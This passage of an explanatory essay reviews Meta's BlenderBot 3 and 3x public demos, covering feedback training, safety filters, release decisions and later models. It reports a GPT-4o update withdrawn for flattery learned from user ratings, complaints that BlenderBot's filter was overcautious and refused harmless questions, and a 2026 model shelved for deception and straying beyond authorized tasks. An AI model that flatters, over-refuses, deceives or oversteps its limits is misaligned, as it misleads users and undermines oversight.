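| Chatbot's messages, sorted by the main reward model, good ones only | 90.3% |
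| Chatbot's messages, sorted by the main reward model, good and bad | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% |

Training directly on the public's ratings helped little, and the replies became less like the examples that laboratory members had written. But a reward model trained on the same ratings could label every message in the data, and these labels produced most of the improvement without any crowdworker ratings in the training. Adding paid crowdworker ratings then contributed about one percentage point. So users did teach the chatbot something, mainly through the reward model, which extended their ratings to millions of other messages.

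The bad examples seem to have added almost nothing to the score (90.4% against 90.3%), although they did bring the replies closer to the laboratory's. All these scores are partly circular, because the main reward model picked the training examples for the last three versions and then graded the results, so those versions were likely to do well. The crowdworkers' ratings of the full-size model are better evidence that the replies improved, but the researchers didn't repeat this comparison of training data at that size.

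### Safety needed its own training

Learning from good and bad ratings did not make the small model safer. Xu and colleagues tested the model on four groups of demo conversations, from harmless to very hostile. In the most hostile group, 64.2% of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 59.8% after training on the ratings. They suggested that the reward model's scores reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the messages it labeled good were unsafe.

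They tried several remedies. Penalizing unsafe replies with the Cringe loss barely improved safety, to 64.8%, and often made the model incoherent, presumably because it had learned what to avoid but not what to say instead. Teaching it to answer unsafe messages with a fixed sentence that changed the subject raised safety to 99.4%, but the model then used that sentence almost everywhere, and the share of replies predicted good fell to 39.7%.

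Xu and colleagues solved this by varying the sentence to name the sensitive topic and penalizing the model for using it in harmless conversations. Safety in the most hostile group reached 99.6%, while the share predicted good returned to 90.4%. The model had mostly learned when to change the subject, as the demo's filter already did. They tested these remedies only on the small model, and their account of the full-size BlenderBot 3x doesn't mention training it to change the subject in this way.

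The researchers also retrained the separate safety classifier on crowdworkers' labels from the demo. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding unsafe messages without raising false alarms, its score on demo data rose from 51 to 98. This exaggerates the improvement, because the old classifier had been running during the demo and the test consisted largely of unsafe replies it had let through to users. Scores on three older datasets stayed about the same. On a fourth, in which crowdworkers had deliberately written messages that were hard to classify, the score fell from 86 to 79.

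### After BlenderBot 3x

The New York Times reported that Meta closed the BlenderBot project in June 2023, the same month that it released BlenderBot 3x. The newspaper gave no reason, and Meta does not appear to have published one. When the project closed, it was still unclear how much repeated cycles could improve the chatbot. The third round of training had still brought a clear gain, but all three rounds used the same batch of demo conversations, and the public had barely tried the resulting chatbot.

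Learning from users also carries a risk when they are honest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check, and noted that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. The methods in the troll study would not catch this, because they look for ratings that differ from other users', and a liking for flattery is widely shared.

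## Was it right to release the demo?

Meta's main argument was that researchers cannot foresee in a laboratory everything the public will say to a chatbot. Its launch post, *BlenderBot 3*, presents the demo as part of the research. In the technical report, Meta's researchers added that the standard safety tests use fixed sets of crowdworker conversations and cannot guarantee that a chatbot will behave well in other conversations.

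Those tests had nonetheless predicted the most embarrassing result. The technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, describes running the 175-billion-parameter model without its safety filter and checking its replies with three automatic tools. At least one tool flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages, but 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages meant to provoke it. The researchers behind OPT-175B, the underlying language model, had also warned of its "high propensity to generate toxic language", as quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s AI Chatbot*. Meta could therefore tell without a public demo that BlenderBot could be offensive, but it needed real users to find out how often people would provoke it and which bad replies would get past the filter.

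The second argument was about openness. Google had not released Meena or its successor LaMDA, and outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, so researchers elsewhere could not examine why such systems failed. Meta published BlenderBot 3's code and training log at launch and the demo conversations later. By then, as Xu and colleagues pointed out, companies were selling chatbots with similar faults and not sharing the data.

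BlenderBot 3x made fewer offensive replies than BlenderBot 3, so critics who had doubted that more data would help were too pessimistic. Vice had called the idea "aspirational at best", arguing that large language models were too unpredictable to guarantee unbiased results and that nobody could reliably separate honest feedback from bad faith. However, learning from good and bad ratings had not by itself made the smaller test model safer, and BlenderBot 3x came out ten months after the public began using BlenderBot 3.

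### Graded access and the release framework

Meta let anyone download the versions of the model itself with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, but academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society had to apply for access to the largest version. Meta's researchers reasoned that the potential for misuse grows with a model's size.

Any American adult could chat with the model, but few people could download it. A chat website is easier to control than a downloaded model because the company running the site can keep the safety filter on, change it or close the site. Someone who has the model's weights, the file containing its parameters, can run the model without the filter, retrain it for another purpose and pass on copies.

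In the safety tests, the tools flagged the 3-billion-parameter model's replies more often than the largest model's in three of four kinds of conversation, so size was only a rough guide to the danger. The case for restricting the largest version must therefore rest on how someone could misuse more capable text generation, such as to produce propaganda. Access on request also depends on the company answering. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, applied for OPT-175B, which Meta had released under the same policy, and got no reply, according to an August 2022 article carried by Finimize. A journalist may not have qualified, but Piper also spoke to an AI researcher who had applied and never received the model.

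*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) proposed an eight-part release framework, and Meta's researchers wrote that they had followed it. Several of the framework's creators worked at Facebook, and Emily Dinan advised on the release of BlenderBot 3, so the framework was not an outside check.

| Part | Advice for a research demo | What Meta did |
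|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Decide what the demo is for | Collected conversations and feedback for research |
| Audience | Consider who will use it, and how many | Admitted any adult in the United States |
| Envisioned impact | Think through likely benefits and harms | Discussed toxic replies and users who might teach falsehoods |
| Impact investigation | Measure harms and try the demo on a smaller group | Ran safety tests and recruited some early users through advertisements |
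| Wider viewpoints | Consult people outside the team | Took advice from colleagues |
| Policies | Limit access and revoke it if new harms appear | Required users to accept terms and filtered messages |
| Transparency | Tell users about the system and its risks | Displayed warnings and a page of questions and answers |
| Feedback | Let users report problems, and act on the reports | Provided a thumbs-down button and an email address, and later retrained the model |

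Meta departed furthest from Dinan and colleagues' suggestions in the size of its audience. For a small research demo, they suggested password protection and a limit on the number of users. Meta opened BlenderBot to a whole country's adults and promoted it on Facebook, where Piper saw an announcement in her feed. Meta could still say that it had followed the framework, because Dinan and colleagues offered their suggestions as guidance and did not want to block useful research except in extreme circumstances.

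A longer private trial might have been falsely reassuring, though, because the users Meta recruited before the launch were much less hostile than those who came afterwards. Meta could have admitted more people in stages and fixed problems between stages. Fewer people would have seen the early failures, and hostile users would probably still have turned up as the audience grew. The technical report doesn't explain why Meta went almost directly from a small advertising trial to a national launch.

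Limiting the demo to the United States had benefits and drawbacks. Meyer, who lives in Germany, noted that Germany does not tolerate Holocaust denial and that its courts might object to some of the chatbot's claims. He also warned that learning only from Americans could give later products an American bias.

### Warnings and people who never used the chatbot

Meta's warnings gave users a fair idea of what to expect. Someone who had just read that the chatbot might be offensive could close the page if it offended them. But the warnings did not protect Marietje Schaake, whom BlenderBot called a terrorist in a conversation with somebody else. She had not accepted any terms, and she learned of the claim only because the user was a colleague.

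Dinan and colleagues gave little attention in their framework to polite, false statements about people outside the conversation. They concentrated on chatbots that produce offensive content, agree with offensive users or give dangerous advice in an emergency, and such statements do not fit easily into any of these categories. The researchers did ask more generally who a system harms and who it benefits, a question that applies to Schaake, who was accused by a chatbot that was collecting research data for Meta.

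A similar complaint about a later Meta product reached court. In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in Delaware. He alleged that Meta AI, the assistant built into the company's apps, had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Meta was liable for the assistant's statements, or whether a warning to users would have protected it.

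### Was BlenderBot good enough to release?

Piper complained instead that BlenderBot was incompetent. She put the same questions to BlenderBot and GPT-3, which was then two years old, and used each model's first answer. When she asked whether to put a dog in the refrigerator on a hot day, GPT-3 advised against it and suggested shade. BlenderBot did so badly that Piper suspected she had triggered its filter for sensitive content, so she switched to harmless requests.

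GPT-3 explained gravity in terms suitable for a five-year-old, but BlenderBot gave a poor answer. When Piper asked for a story about lava mermaids for the same child, BlenderBot recommended *Room*, a film about a woman whose captor repeatedly rapes her. It also kept bringing up Genghis Khan, because the character it had adopted for that user was obsessed with him, and it credited him with founding universities that do not exist.

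Piper argued that Meta's team must have known that other language models were better. They had at least some evidence of this, because Meta's own raters had found BlenderBot 3's answers less sensible than InstructGPT's. Meta left that result out of its launch post and reported only that BlenderBot 3 was more current and more specific. But Meta's published tests did not compare the two models on everyday requests like Piper's, and Piper asked too few questions to show how large the gap was.

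A research chatbot can produce useful data without being the best available, but Piper worried that Meta had promoted a poor one to an enormous audience, who might conclude that AI was still a joke. She thought the theory that Meta had done this deliberately was almost certainly wrong. She thought it more likely that the company had fallen behind and did not want to admit it.

### Was it too cautious?

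Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave nearly the opposite diagnosis in January 2023. The Washington Post quoted him saying BlenderBot had been boring because it "was made safe". He blamed excessive caution about content, including the way the chatbot changed the subject when users raised sensitive topics.

This is partly true. The filter blocked a harmless question about whether Mark Zuckerberg was a good chief executive, and a user who hit several such refusals would reasonably have found the chatbot dull. Xu and colleagues also found that a small model changed the subject too often after they trained it to do so, but they mostly fixed this without making the model less safe, so a chatbot did not have to be that dull to be safe.

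The demo conversations give a rough idea of how much the filter could explain. Crowdworkers judged 16.9% of the chatbot's messages bad and chose a reason for each. The table leaves out inappropriate messages.

| Problem with the chatbot's message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the user's last message | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Off topic | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Nonsensical | 5.3% | 7.6% |
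| Repetitive | 1.1% | 2.0% |

An abrupt change of subject could fall into either of the first two categories, which together account for about half of the bad messages. Subject changes do not explain the repetition and probably explain little of the nonsense. Even in the first two categories, the filter was probably not the main cause. The combined rate for those categories was 7.5% in standard conversations and 10.8% in adversarial ones, a fairly small difference given that the safety classifier flagged far more messages in adversarial conversations. The comparison is imperfect because crowdworkers may have accepted a change of subject as a reasonable answer to abuse.

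They also had no category for "boring", though a message can be relevant and sensible but still dull. Before the launch, crowdworkers in short conversations had marked 88.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages as engaging. That was a large majority, but lower than the 93.9% for the first BlenderBot, which offered fewer facts and more chat.

LeCun's explanation also leaves out the offensive replies. The filter missed antisemitic claims that contained no insult. Making it less strict would have reduced the false alarms but let more offensive replies through. A more accurate filter could have reduced both problems, but it would not have helped with the gravity and lava mermaid examples.

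### What the interface contributed

How engaging the chatbot seemed also depended on the web page around it. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) studied this for Meta in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, with 40 participants in the United States. Each participant chatted with BlenderBot 3 for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. Half saw a simple, abstract face on the screen.

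Adding the face to the same chatbot raised its average score for emotional awareness from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5. Its score for being engaging rose from 3.2 to 3.8, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Only the first result is convincing, because the study compared 13 ratings and had only 20 people in each group. Most participants did not think the face had affected them.

A face is not clearly an improvement for a public demo. It may keep people talking, but in this study it also made them credit a program with more emotional awareness for no good reason. Xu and colleagues cited the study, before its publication, as evidence that a friendly face can encourage friendly conversations, but the published results do not show this. Behrooz and colleagues did not report how friendly the participants were, and the chatbot's own friendliness score barely changed, from 4.1 to 4.2.

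The study also helps explain why so few users rated messages. Several participants did not want to interrupt a conversation to judge it, and one said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." Participants were similarly reluctant to stop and check how BlenderBot had produced a message, and mostly wanted that feature when something had gone wrong. After BlenderBot said it had deleted its Facebook account, Vice used the feature and found that the chatbot had drawn on an article about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had misused Facebook users' data.

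Behrooz and colleagues recommended putting explanations in a separate voice so users could tell the system's messages from the chatbot's. They also advised against the word "bot", which made some people expect customer service. A different setting might have improved users' behavior. Xu and colleagues mention LIGHT, an earlier Meta role-playing game in which most people behaved well when the game scored them for staying in character.

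### Galactica, ChatGPT and Llama

Meta's next prominent demo had fewer safeguards and fared worse. In November 2022 the company opened Galactica, a language model for science, and took the demo down after three days. Carpenter (2023) described its output as "woefully biased and uninformed" in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*. Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, later said the overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). A base model has had only general pre-training. The team wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, much as the BlenderBot team had wanted ordinary conversations, but journalists asked about other things.

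OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month, and it quickly became far more popular than either. A few months later, Popular Science noted that BlenderBot was still available but more constrained than ChatGPT. This fits LeCun's explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two chatbots differed in more than their caution. OpenAI had started from a different language model and trained it on people's example answers and their rankings of alternative replies. It had also built ChatGPT to carry out requests, while Meta meant BlenderBot to be a friendly conversation partner with its own personality. ChatGPT was also cautious and refused many requests. A fair test of LeCun's explanation would compare versions of the same chatbot with strict and loose filters.

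Changing only the underlying model could make a large difference. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama, a newer Meta language model, on BlenderBot 3's training tasks. Crowdworkers rated 72.3% and 75.8% of the Llama versions' replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The researchers suggested that Llama scored lower because it had seen less conversation in pre-training, though the Llama versions were also smaller.

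LeCun also gave a commercial explanation for ChatGPT's lead. In a January 2023 tweet quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*, he argued that flawed demos hurt established companies more than startups. If Google and Meta had not released anything like ChatGPT, he wrote, "it's not because they can't. It's because they won't." But Meta had tried twice in the previous six months. Carpenter thought ChatGPT had succeeded partly because it was reliable enough to be useful, which is closer to Piper's explanation than to LeCun's.

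Meta went back to graded access for Llama, offering the model to approved researchers in February 2023 without a public chatbot. Within about a week, someone had leaked the weights online. Meta had been able to take down its Galactica demo, but it could not recall copies of the weights. In July 2023 it made the next version, Llama 2, free for research and most commercial uses. LeCun told Fast Company Middle East that wide access would help improve the technology and keep a few engineers in Silicon Valley from controlling it, though he accepted that some people would abuse it.

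### Holding a model back

More recently, a company held back a model because of its own tests. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

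Laboratory tests can thus give a company enough reason to wait, even if they miss problems that the public would find. BlenderBot posed different risks, because it could search the web and talk but not carry out tasks for users. OpenAI also had earlier models in wide public use and could learn from them while it held one back. Meta had no comparable chatbot in 2022, so by waiting it would have given up more of the data it wanted.
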